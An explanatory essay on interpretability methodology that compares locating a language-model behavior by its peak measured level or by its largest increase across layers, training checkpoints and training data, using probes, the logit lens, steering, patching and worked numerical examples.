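# Locating a behavior by its peak level or by its largest increase, across layers, checkpoints and training data

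## Layers, checkpoints and training examples as places to look for a cause

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction through a sequence of layers. What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts in many small steps, each using a batch of example texts. Researchers can therefore look for the source of a behavior in at least three places: the layers, the stages of training, and the training examples. They usually measure some quantity at every layer, stage or example, then name the one where it is highest or the one where it rose most.

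In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, the peak level and the largest increase can occur at different layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave the model sums such as "2 + 5 =" and checked at each layer how often its internal state already pointed to the right answer. Through layer 19 it never did. The share was 26.4% at layer 21, 54.5% at layer 22, 68.6% at layer 23 and 64.3% at layer 24. It peaked at layer 23, but its largest increase, 28 percentage points, came at layer 22. An engineer who wants to change the model's answers by altering its internal state at a single layer could pick either one, or try both before choosing, because these percentages alone don't establish which would work better.

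### The running vector that every layer adds to

A model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which in Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, h_0 is the token's starting vector, and block_l is the computation in layer l. This computation consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes one token at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

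The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, as some layers seem to do. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that h_l is the starting vector plus the outputs of every layer up to l. A measurement on the vector at layer 23 therefore reflects everything the model has done so far, and only the last term in the sum comes from layer 23 itself.

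### Reading the vector without touching it

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools of this field into those that observe a model's internal state and those that alter it. A probe is an observing tool. To build one, a researcher runs labeled inputs through the model, records the vector at one layer for each input, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from those vectors alone, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on new inputs. Training a separate classifier for each layer gives a curve of accuracy over depth.

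Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. They explained that a layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input, but it can make that information easier to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw computer code for the same picture. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. In a language model, attention can bring a token information from its neighbors, so the argument holds for the text as a whole but not for one token's vector. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes had the lowest error at the last block, 0.31, while the largest single drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, came two blocks earlier.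 Gemma's sums are therefore not the only case in which the best level and the largest improvement occur at different layers.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with probes. A flexible probe may memorize its training data, which researchers can check for by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's. A harder problem is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good probe shows that the vector encodes a property but not whether the model uses it.

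The logit lens needs no training. Every layer's vector has the same length, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to a middle layer and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Billa's percentages, which come from this tool, are the share of sums for which the right answer ranked first. But a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first later, as Lincroft and colleagues warn, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

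Researchers can also look for a direction in the space of vectors. They average the vectors for texts that have some property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements. Their difference-of-means direction is μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean for the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean for the false ones. How far a new vector extends along this direction serves as a measure of truth.

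### Changing the vector and watching the output

The same direction can also serve as a lever. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of it to the vector while the model runs,

h_l ← h_l + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and then looks at whether the output changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion concepts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and put them to all of these uses: as probes, under the logit lens and for steering. Reusing a vector like this makes it easy to assume that the best layer for reading is also the best layer for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, describe that assumption as standard practice that almost nobody tests.

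In ablation, the researcher removes the information in an activation by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then checks which behavior breaks. An activation is any internal value the model computes, such as the vector at one layer or the output of one attention unit.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a real run on a slightly different input. Marks and Tegmark had a model judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They first ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the vectors. Then they ran the Chicago prompt, replaced the vector at one layer and one token with the saved one, ran the later layers, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Repeating this for each layer and token showed where a swap shifts the answer.

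A place on such a map is not necessarily where the model computed the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention unit in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". If a researcher feeds this model random words and patches in only the neuron's saved output, the model still produces "Prize", because that output already contains what the attention unit contributed. This shows that the neuron's output is sufficient. To show that the attention unit is necessary, the researcher has to patch a corrupted activation into a normal run.

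### Checkpoints and training data

Training has the same additive form as the residual stream. After step t the weights are

θ_t = θ_(t-1) + update_t

where the update depends on the batch of examples at that step. Developers save copies of the weights along the way. These are checkpoints, and a researcher can give each of them the same test, which yields a curve over training time much like the probe's curve over depth. It is possible to draw both at once: Alain and Bengio took probe readings throughout a small network at the start of training and again at the end.

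Training-data attribution, as *MAGIC* (2025) defines it, is predicting how a model's behavior changes with the choice of training data. In the usual setup, which *TRAK* (2023) describes, a method takes a model and one output of interest and scores every training example by its importance to that output. The estimated effect of an example is called its influence. One could check this estimate directly by retraining the model without the example and comparing the two results, but doing so for millions of examples would take too much compute, so the field works with estimates.

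### Level, increment, write and response

The level is the value of the measured quantity at one place, such as 68.6% at layer 23. The increment is the level at one place minus the level at the place before it, such as 14 points at layer 23 and 28 points at layer 22. The peak rule selects the place with the highest level, and the increase rule selects the one with the largest increment.

A write is the vector that one layer adds or the change in weights that one training step makes (block_l or update_t in the formulas above). It differs from an increment, which is the difference between two readings, and a given probe may pick up only part of a write. The response is how much the final behavior changes when someone intervenes at a given place.

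| | Depth | Training time | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Probe or lens reading at a layer | Test score at a checkpoint | Influence score of an example at the final model |
| Increment | Reading at a layer minus the reading one layer earlier | Score at a checkpoint minus the score at the previous one | No exact equivalent; the nearest is the example's effects added up over the run |
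| Write | The vector that the layer adds | The weight update at one step | The example's share of the updates |
| Response | Change in the output after steering, ablation or patching at the layer | Change in the final model after altering training at that point | Change in the final model after retraining without the example |

Papers use their own terms for levels and increments. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) calls the level at each layer "separation", which is the distance between two class means divided by the spread within the classes. Henry calls the increment "velocity", which is the change in a smoothed version of separation from one layer to the next.

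Response is measured in the final output or the final model, and a change that is detectable where someone makes it may not reach either one. The share that does reach them is the change's transmission. In *Stories in Space* (2026), probes detected steering at the layer where it was applied, but the effect faded within a few layers. Developers save checkpoints only occasionally, so one increment between checkpoints usually combines the writes of many training steps.

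The distinction between peak level and largest increase fits training data badly. Layers and training steps come in a fixed order, but the order of examples is typically random and changes on each pass through the data, so subtracting the previous example's score would mean nothing. The practical choice is between scoring an example at the final model and adding up its effects over the whole run. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes how sensitive the finished model is to an example from how much the example contributed during the training that produced the model. A researcher can test the sensitivity by training the model further with and without the example. To measure the contribution, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) follows the example's effect through the steps of the run. This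 method needs only a few checkpoints and can attribute behavior to data from different stages of training.

### What "where is it?" can mean

Some of the disagreement over these rules arises because asking where a model "has" a concept or an ability can mean three things. It can mean where an observer can read it, which probes, the logit lens and test scores address. It can mean where the model produces it, that is, which components' writes brought it about. It can also mean where a change would alter the behavior. The answers already differ in the Nobel example. An observer with a logit lens finds "Prize" only after the neuron has fired, but the attention unit and the neuron produce it together, and a researcher can break it by interfering with either. For real models, Henry similarly distinguishes where a concept is most legible, which the best layer for a probe shows, from how it got there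 and where the causal work happens.

There are three views on how to pick a place. On the first, the engineer with the sums should pick layer 23, where the level peaks, because the answer is most fully formed there. On the second, she should pick layer 22, where the level increases most, because a steep rise marks where the model is producing the answer. On the third, neither number can replace altering the state at each candidate layer and measuring the effect on the output.

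## Why the highest value and the largest increase can point to different places

Every level is the starting level plus all the increments up to that place:

m_i = m_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ... + Δ_i

Here m_i is the level at place i and Δ_i is the increment there. If the curve has a single hump, its peak is the last place with a positive increment, however small. The increase rule selects the place with the largest increment, which usually comes earlier.

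The largest increase usually comes before the peak because a smooth curve flattens as it nears its maximum, where its slope is zero. In the invented series 2, 10, 32, 50, 58, 60, 59, the largest increase is 22, at place 3, while the peak is at place 6, where the increase is only 2. On a curve with one peak, the two places coincide only when the largest increase is also the last, as when a score jumps and then slips back.

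If a test score improves throughout training, its peak is always at the final checkpoint, while the location of its largest increase depends on the data. On curves with several humps, the largest increase can come after the peak. For example, the invented levels 5, 9, 3, 8 peak at place 2 and rise most at place 4. Curves with several humps are common over depth. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept in each model, each around its own local peak.

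### Changing the metric

A researcher can report the same result as an accuracy or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Here are some invented accuracies on both scales:

| Place | Accuracy | Increment | Log-odds | Increment in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | – | 0.00 | – |
| 2 | .70 | **.20** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | .88 | .18 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
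| 4 | **.98** | .10 | **3.89** | **1.90** |
| 5 | .97 | −.01 | 3.48 | −0.42 |

The peak is at place 4 on both scales, but the largest increase moves from place 2 to place 4 when accuracy is converted to log-odds. A strictly increasing function keeps numbers in the same order, so the peak can't move, but it can change which increase is largest. An increase on the new scale is roughly the old increase times the slope of the function. For log-odds, the slope at accuracy p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at .50 and 51 at .98, so gains near the top get much more weight. The step from .50 to .70 removes 40% of the remaining errors, while the step from .88 to .98 removes 83% of them. Which step is the bigger improvement depends on what the researcher cares about and can't be determined from the data. The largest increase is sure to stay in the same place only if the change of scale multiplies by a positive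 constant and adds a constant, as in turning fractions into percentages.

In Billa's sums in Gemma-2-2B, the share of right answers increases most at layer 22, but its log-odds increase most at an earlier layer. The share was zero through layer 19, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so the log-odds make an infinite jump at the first layer with any right answers, which must be layer 20 or 21. The peak is layer 23 on both scales. The engineer could avoid the infinity by adding a small constant to every share, but the size of the jump would then depend on the constant.

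The peak is sure to stay at the same layer only when the new metric re-expresses the same number. Averaging over many prompts can move it. In an invented example, the right answers to two prompts have probabilities of .99 and .10 at one layer and .80 and .40 at another. The first layer has the higher average log-odds (1.20 against 0.49), but the second has the higher average probability (.60 against .545).

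*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result with real data. The experiment corrupted the prompt with random noise, patched the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and compared the effect at the last token of the sentence's subject with the effect elsewhere. The ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. The last subject token therefore had the larger effect when measured by probability, but the smaller effect when measured by logit difference.

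Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics conflict. They patched a smaller GPT-2 model on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15, and its probability jumped at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. They argue that each layer's addition to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a nearly fixed amount. Adding 2 to one token's score can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference therefore seems the right metric for dividing credit among layers, but it is less helpful to someone who cares about the probability itself.

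Researchers disagree about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly, partly because the answer can depend on the metric. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes some of the reported jumps to the choice of metric, but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics within single training runs.

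### Changing the axis

The horizontal axis offers the same freedom. Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints and gets these invented scores:

| Training step | Score | Gain per doubling of steps | Gain per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .10 | – | – |
| 2,000 | .30 | .20 | **.20** |
| 4,000 | .55 | **.25** | .125 |
| 8,000 | **.65** | .10 | .025 |

The score rises fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000 when measured per step, but between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when measured per doubling. The peak is at step 8,000 on either scale, because rescaling the axis doesn't change which score is highest. The raw increase between checkpoints equals the gain per doubling here only because the developer saved a checkpoint at each doubling. When the increase rule is applied to raw increases, its result therefore depends partly on the saving schedule. A sparse schedule can also make the peak rule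 miss the true peak, but it doesn't change which of the saved checkpoints scored highest.

Some training steps change the weights more than others, so gradual learning would look sudden when plotted against the step count if the steps became larger for a while. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models acquire syntax, tests whether this could explain an abrupt transition by replotting the curve against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had traveled. The transition was abrupt on every axis, which is good evidence that the pace of learning really changed. The same check is easy to run when dating a capability by its fastest rise.

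Layers also differ in how much they change the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stayed relatively high through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again only in the last few. The layer where a behavior increases most may therefore not be the one where it increases most per unit of change in the stream.

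### The noise in a difference

Every measured level contains some error, if only because a test has a limited number of questions. Suppose the errors at two neighboring places, e_i and e_(i-1), both have variance s², and their correlation is r. The error in the increment then has variance

Var(e_i − e_(i-1)) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

When errors in neighboring measurements are uncorrelated (r = 0), the increment has twice the error variance of a single level. The two variances are equal at r = 0.5, and at r = 0.9 the increment has only a fifth of the level's variance. Taking differences therefore increases the error variance only when neighboring errors share less than half of their variance (r < 0.5).

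How correlated the errors are depends on the experiment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend comparing two language models on the same questions. If the same questions tend to be hard for both models, much of the error cancels in the difference. Curves over depth usually get this benefit automatically. For example, Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for 201 mathematical concepts at successive layers from one fixed collection of texts, so an odd batch of texts would shift the results at neighboring layers in much the same way.

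Checkpoints are harder to compare. Reusing the same questions cancels the noise from the choice of questions, but the weights also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A one-point rise between two late checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a real change. Averaging over several checkpoints reduces this noise but makes it harder to tell exactly when a change happened.

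Noise affects the peak rule as well as the increase rule, because finding a peak also means comparing levels. If the errors are unrelated and each level has error variance s², the difference between two levels has variance 2s². The difference between two increments has variance 4s², or 6s² if they are adjacent, because adjacent increments share the middle level. Suppose the invented accuracies above came from 500 fresh questions at each place. The increments of .20 and .18 differ by 2 points, with a standard error of about 5 points, so choosing between places 2 and 3 by largest increase is close to guessing. The top two levels, .98 and .97, differ by 1 point with a standard error of about 1 point, so that difference is not convincing either. The peak rule's likely mistake is milder, though, because the place it picks may have a level almost as high as the true peak's.

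Smoothing helps, but it blurs the location. Henry averages each level with its two neighbors before taking differences, because raw differences between layers are noisy. The two middle levels then cancel, and what remains is

v(l) = (S(l+1) − S(l−2)) / 3

where S is separation and v is velocity. This is the average rise over three layers. If separation jumps at layer 10 and is flat elsewhere, the velocity is the same at layers 9, 10 and 11, so it can't show which of them made the jump. Henry sensibly uses velocity as a diagnostic and takes the boundaries of the zones from the separation curve itself.

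### Writes and transmission

Perfect measurements would still leave the main difficulty, which is that an intervention has to survive the rest of the network. A simple model makes this precise. Let m_i be the amount of some property in the residual stream after layer i, as a single number, starting from m_0 = 0. Each layer multiplies the amount it receives by a factor a_i and adds a new amount u_i:

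m_i = a_i m_(i-1) + u_i

If a_i is 1, the layer passes everything on, and if a_i is 0.25, it removes three quarters of what was there. Layers can only add to the stream, so a layer removes part of what is there by adding a negative copy of that part. The layer's total output is (a_i − 1)m_(i-1) + u_i. From here on, "write" means only u_i, the part that doesn't depend on the amount already present.

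The increment is that total output:

Δ_i = u_i + (a_i − 1)m_(i-1)

A layer's increment equals what it writes only if the layer leaves the existing amount alone or there was nothing there before. Otherwise, a layer can write a lot and still show a small or negative increment, because it erases about as much or more. Csordás and colleagues run into this problem when they check whether each layer's output points along the existing stream (strengthening it) or against it (erasing it). They warn that their measure doesn't capture new content when the layer also erases or strengthens old content.

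Now follow a change made at layer i. Every later layer multiplies it by its own factor, so its transmission is the product of those factors:

T_i = a_(i+1) × a_(i+2) × ... × a_n

For the last layer, T_n is 1. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the final amount as a sum of writes, each reduced or amplified on its way:

m_n = T_1 u_1 + T_2 u_2 + ... + T_n u_n

The effect of an intervention now depends on what kind it is:

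- Deleting the write at layer i (setting u_i to zero) lowers the final amount by T_i u_i.
- Erasing the state at layer i (setting m_i to zero) lowers it by T_i m_i.
- Adding a fixed amount d at layer i, as in steering, raises it by T_i d.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives the version of this recursion for training steps, with vectors instead of single numbers.

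### When every layer passes everything on

This example has four layers with invented writes of 1, 4, 3 and −0.25, and every a is 1. The last three columns show how much each intervention changes the final amount, which is 7.75.

| Layer | Write | Level | Increment | Transmission | Drop from erasing the state | Drop from deleting the write | Rise from adding d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | d |
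| 2 | 4 | 5 | **4** | 1 | 5 | **4** | d |
| 3 | 3 | **8** | 3 | 1 | **8** | 3 | d |
| 4 | −0.25 | 7.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 7.75 | −0.25 | d |

The peak rule and the increase rule give different layers, each suited to a different intervention. The peak is at layer 3, which is the best place to erase the state because erasing there removes everything that three layers have built up. The largest increase is at layer 2, which is the best place to delete a write. Neither rule helps with steering, since adding d works equally well everywhere.

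The engineer with Gemma's sums has to decide what she wants to do before choosing a layer. She also has to assume that every later layer passes her change on in full, because the percentages don't measure that.

### When a later layer erases

If the writes stay the same but a_3 is 0.25, layer 3 removes three quarters of what it receives before adding its 3. The levels become 1, 5, 4.25 and 4.

| Layer | Write | Level | Increment | Transmission | Drop from erasing the state | Drop from deleting the write | Rise from adding d |
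|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25d |
| 2 | 4 | **5** | **4** | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25d |
| 3 | 3 | 4.25 | −0.75 | 1 | **4.25** | **3** | **d** |
| 4 | −0.25 | 4 | −0.25 | 1 | 4 | −0.25 | **d** |

Both rules now point to layer 2, and both are wrong, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that either is right. Layer 3 is the best place for erasing and for deleting a write, and it ties with layer 4 for steering. Its increment is −0.75, so anyone looking for an increase would skip it, even though it wrote +3, three quarters of the final amount.

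Skipping layer 3 would also be misleading. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer by passing its input straight to the next one, which removes the layer's whole increment and lowers the final amount by T_i Δ_i. For layer 3, T_i Δ_i is −0.75, so skipping it would raise the final amount from 4 to 4.75. A researcher might conclude that layer 3 works against the behavior, even though it is the main contributor.

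The two tables have something in common that the raw levels hide. In both, the drop from erasing the state is the running total of the drops from deleting writes:

T_i m_i = T_1 u_1 + T_2 u_2 + ... + T_i u_i

One is a level and the other is its increment. So the peak rule and the increase rule each work for their own intervention if the researcher first multiplies every level by its transmission. With a_3 = 0.25, the weighted levels are 0.25, 1.25, 4.25 and 4, and both the highest value and the largest rise are at layer 3. When every a equals 1, the weighting changes nothing, so the unweighted rules worked there.

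The levels don't determine the transmission. The same levels (1, 5, 4.25 and 4) would result if every a were 1 and the writes were 1, 4, −0.75 and −0.25. Then layer 2 would be the best place both to erase the state and to delete a write. The two networks would have identical probe curves, but the best interventions on them would differ. A researcher could try to estimate a_3 by checking, over many prompts, how strongly the level after layer 3 depends on the level before it, but that works only if the layer's write is unrelated to what it receives. Intervening is more reliable. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) showed that later attention units in a four-layer model erased an earlier unit's output, and that most of the erasing stopped when the researchers blocked that output from reaching the later units.

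Small losses at each layer also compound. If each of 20 later layers passes on 90% of a change, only 12% of it reaches the end. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar exponential decay across layers for vectors injected into Llama 3.1 8B. If each of the 20 layers amplified the change by 10% instead, it would reach the end at almost seven times its original size.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a matrix counterpart of T, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the vector at one layer affects the final vector, averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a direction selected by this averaging can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in the activations. A direction can therefore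 account for much of that variation but have little effect on the output, or the reverse. They also caution that the average matrix need not behave like the matrix for any single prompt, so a layer that transmits well on average may transmit poorly on a given prompt.

### What the transmission model leaves out

Real layers aren't linear, so transmission can depend on the size of the change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives an exact expression for steering at layer l. The final vector is

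h_l + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers write during the steered run. The added vector αv reaches the end intact. But the later layers compute their outputs afresh from the altered stream, and nothing forces R to change in proportion to α. A value of T measured with a gentle push may be wrong for a hard one.

The effects of separate writes don't always add up either. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two hypothetical circuits in which a component C depends on A and B. Suppose the behavior is worth 10 points, and A and B are deleted one at a time. If C needs both, each deletion removes all 10 points. If C needs only one of them, neither deletion removes any, because the other component is enough. Deleting both together removes 10 points in either circuit, so neither fits the transmission model, in which separate effects always sum to the joint effect.

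Later layers can also react to the intervention itself. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. If compensation were proportional to the loss, a smaller *a* would account for it. A smaller *a* can't account for a backup that becomes active only after an ablation, because T is then high for a small change and low for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the amount of compensation varies a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original effect, in which case T would have to be negative.

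A single number also can't represent a direction that turns. Researchers usually compute a new direction v_i at each layer and measure the level along it. The increment then has two parts:

m_i − m_(i-1) = block_i · v_i + h_(i-1) · (v_i − v_(i-1))

The dots stand for inner products, which measure how far one vector extends along another. The block_i term is what the layer added. The other term comes entirely from the change of direction, and it can be large even if the layer added nothing along v_i. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion to Henry's paper, follows 17 concepts through 29 models and finds that their directions rotate substantially while separation is building up. The increase rule tends to select layers from this stretch, where its readings are most likely to mix the two terms.

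Even at one layer, the direction that best reveals a concept may differ from the one that best produces it. Gangloff compared each mathematical concept's direction with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. At the layer used for steering in a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For such concepts, a probe reading and a steering experiment involve almost unrelated directions in the stream, so m and d measure different things.

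## The view that the peak shows where to intervene

A good argument supports the peak rule for steering, because of how researchers usually build the direction they add. Suppose the engineer wants Gemma-2-2B to answer "9" more often. At each layer she computes the difference of means between the prompts whose answer is 9 and the rest, and adds it to the vectors of the rest at that layer. The amount she adds is a level, since it is the gap the model has built up between the two kinds of prompt by that layer. In the transmission model, adding a gap of m_i at layer i raises the final amount by T_i m_i, as much as erasing a state of that size would lower it. If later layers pass everything on, the best layer is therefore the one where the level peaks. The argument fails if she rescales the directions from all layers to the same length, because she then adds the same amount at every layer.

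A high level also makes the direction easier to estimate. Where the two groups of vectors overlap, the difference between their averages depends heavily on which texts she chose, so part of the push goes in irrelevant directions. Levels also often peak late in the network, which leaves few layers that could erase the change. It also leaves few that could use it, which may matter for behaviors more complex than a one-word answer.

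Steering methods have used versions of the rule since at least 2024. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers by probe accuracy and intervenes at the top few. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector to classify the texts that produced it, and steers only at layers where the F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) is above 0.7.

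### A test on one-word answers

Billa tested the peak rule against a search over every layer. The level in this study, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first. The lens includes the model's rescaling just before the unembedding. The prompts came from five families: sums, facts about places ("Paris is the capital of"), sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word changes ("The opposite of hot is") and analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to"). In each family, Billa picked one target answer, such as "9" or "November", and steered the other prompts towards it in the way just described at every layer of Gemma-2-2B (numbered 0 to 25). The response is how much the probability of the target rose.

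| Family | Best of all layers | Peak of A_lin, last layer excluded | First layer at 90% of the peak | Always layer 24 | Peak of a trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | .350 | .350 | .284 | .350 | .004 |
| Word changes | .244 | .243 | .244 | .243 | – |
| Analogies | .149 | .149 | .081 | .149 | – |
| Sums | .130 | .130 | .130 | .120 | .113 |
| Places | .084 | .084 | .080 | .066 | .034 |

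For the sums, A_lin rises most at layer 22 and peaks at layer 23. Steering worked best at layer 23, so the peak correctly showed where to intervene. Billa doesn't give the response at layer 22, so we don't know how much less effective steering was there.

Billa never tested the increase rule. The closest policy tested was steering at the first layer where A_lin reaches 90% of its peak. For the sums this is again layer 23, because A_lin at layer 22 is .545, below the required .617. For word changes the policy did better than steering at the peak by .001, and for places it kept 95% of the best response. But it kept only 81% for sequences and 54% for analogies, so steering at an earlier layer can lose much of the response.

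The increase rule would probably have given an even earlier layer on sequences. A_lin was at most .10 at layer 18, .60 at layer 20 and .711 at its peak in layer 24. Unless the curve dipped between these layers, the largest increase was at layer 19 or 20, before the 90% layer. The sequence result is therefore some evidence against the increase rule, but not much, because only 10 prompts had "November" as their answer. The analogy result is weaker evidence because its direction was built from three prompts.

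### How much of this is just depth?

Always steering at layer 24, without measuring anything, would have matched the peak rule on three families and fallen short of it by .010 and .018 on the other two, so most of the benefit came from steering late. The peak rule has a clear advantage over the common habit of steering at the middle layer. When Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris", steering at the middle layer had no effect, but steering at layer 22, where A_lin peaked for these prompts, made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The comparison gave the same result on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, another small open model.

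Across Gemma's 26 layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and the response ranged from .72 to .87, depending on the family. But A_lin and the response both tend to rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. Billa therefore computed a partial correlation, which removes the straight-line trend with layer number. It was .507 over all 130 combinations of layer and family, which corresponds to about a quarter of the remaining variation. For the places family alone, it was .372 and not statistically significant (p = .067).

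Another check was to shuffle the responses within each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real one. This rules out chance, but a trend with depth could still explain the correlation, because shuffling removes that trend too.

A second measure in the same study makes depth look more important. Billa nudged the vector at each layer in random directions and measured how strongly the rest of the network amplified the nudge. This sensitivity doesn't measure how well a layer represents any concept, but it correlated with the response more strongly than A_lin did in three of the five families. For the sums, the correlation was −.99, against +.72 for A_lin. Steering worked better where the later layers amplified random nudges less, which was mostly near the end of the network.

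### The last layer

For the places family, the rule's success depends on whether the last layer is included. In one of Billa's tables, A_lin peaks at layer 25, the last layer, where steering achieved 0.1% of the best response, which came at layer 22. The table used for the figures above excludes the last layer, and there the same rule achieves 100% of the best response.

Excluding the last layer is reasonable, because the reading there is evidently wrong. After the last layer, the logit lens does the same calculation as the model, so the reading should equal the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. Gemma answered 60.1% of the place prompts correctly, but A_lin at layer 25, the last layer, was only .280. For the sums, the figures were 65.7% and .573. Billa traces a similar drop in Qwen and Pythia models to a mismatch in the rescaling step, but correcting for this didn't remove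 the drop in Gemma. Anyone using the rule should exclude the last layer before looking at the results.

Steering sequences at layer 24 raised the target's probability by .350 in one of Billa's tables and by .157 in another, so only comparisons within a table are safe.

### Which concepts can be steered at all

The study's highest correlations concern whether a concept can be steered at any layer, rather than where to intervene. Comparing the original families with one another gave a correlation of only .18, because they differ in how many answers they have and how their prompts look. So Billa built 25 controlled families, each with two possible answers (such as metal and wood, or Europe and Asia), about 22 items per answer, and the same templates for both. Across 23 or 24 of these, the correlation between a family's peak A_lin and its strongest response at any layer was .86 on three small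 models, .90 on Qwen-7B and .91 on Llama-8B.

These figures support using peak levels to choose concepts. They aren't evidence about choosing layers, because each family contributes only its highest level and its best response, which may come from different layers. Billa suggests expecting little from a concept whose peak is below .05 and trying one whose peak is above .1. The engineer could screen concepts on a smaller model, because peaks on Qwen-1.5B correlated at .85 with responses on Llama-8B.

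Part of the correlation is a floor effect. Steering usually does nothing in families where the right answer never ranks first at any layer, and these families cluster at zero and inflate the overall correlation. Among families with a peak above .1, the correlation fell to .50 on Pythia-2.8B and .52 on Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between .84 and .93 on the two Qwen models and Llama-8B.

Billa names two misses on Gemma, parity and gender. Parity (even or odd) had a peak of .265 but a response of only .006. Gender (he or she) had the highest peak, .495, but Billa's discussion gives it a response of .012. Billa explains that Gemma already assigned "she" a probability of about .4, which left little room to improve. That explanation is weak, because a probability of .4 leaves .6 to gain. The appendix, however, lists a response of .151 for gender, which would make it one of the stronger families and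 not a miss.

### Why it matters what the peak is a peak of

Billa explains the successes by output alignment. Let C stand for the final rescaling followed by the unembedding, so that C turns a vector into scores for every token. If C is roughly linear, adding a direction d to the vector gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

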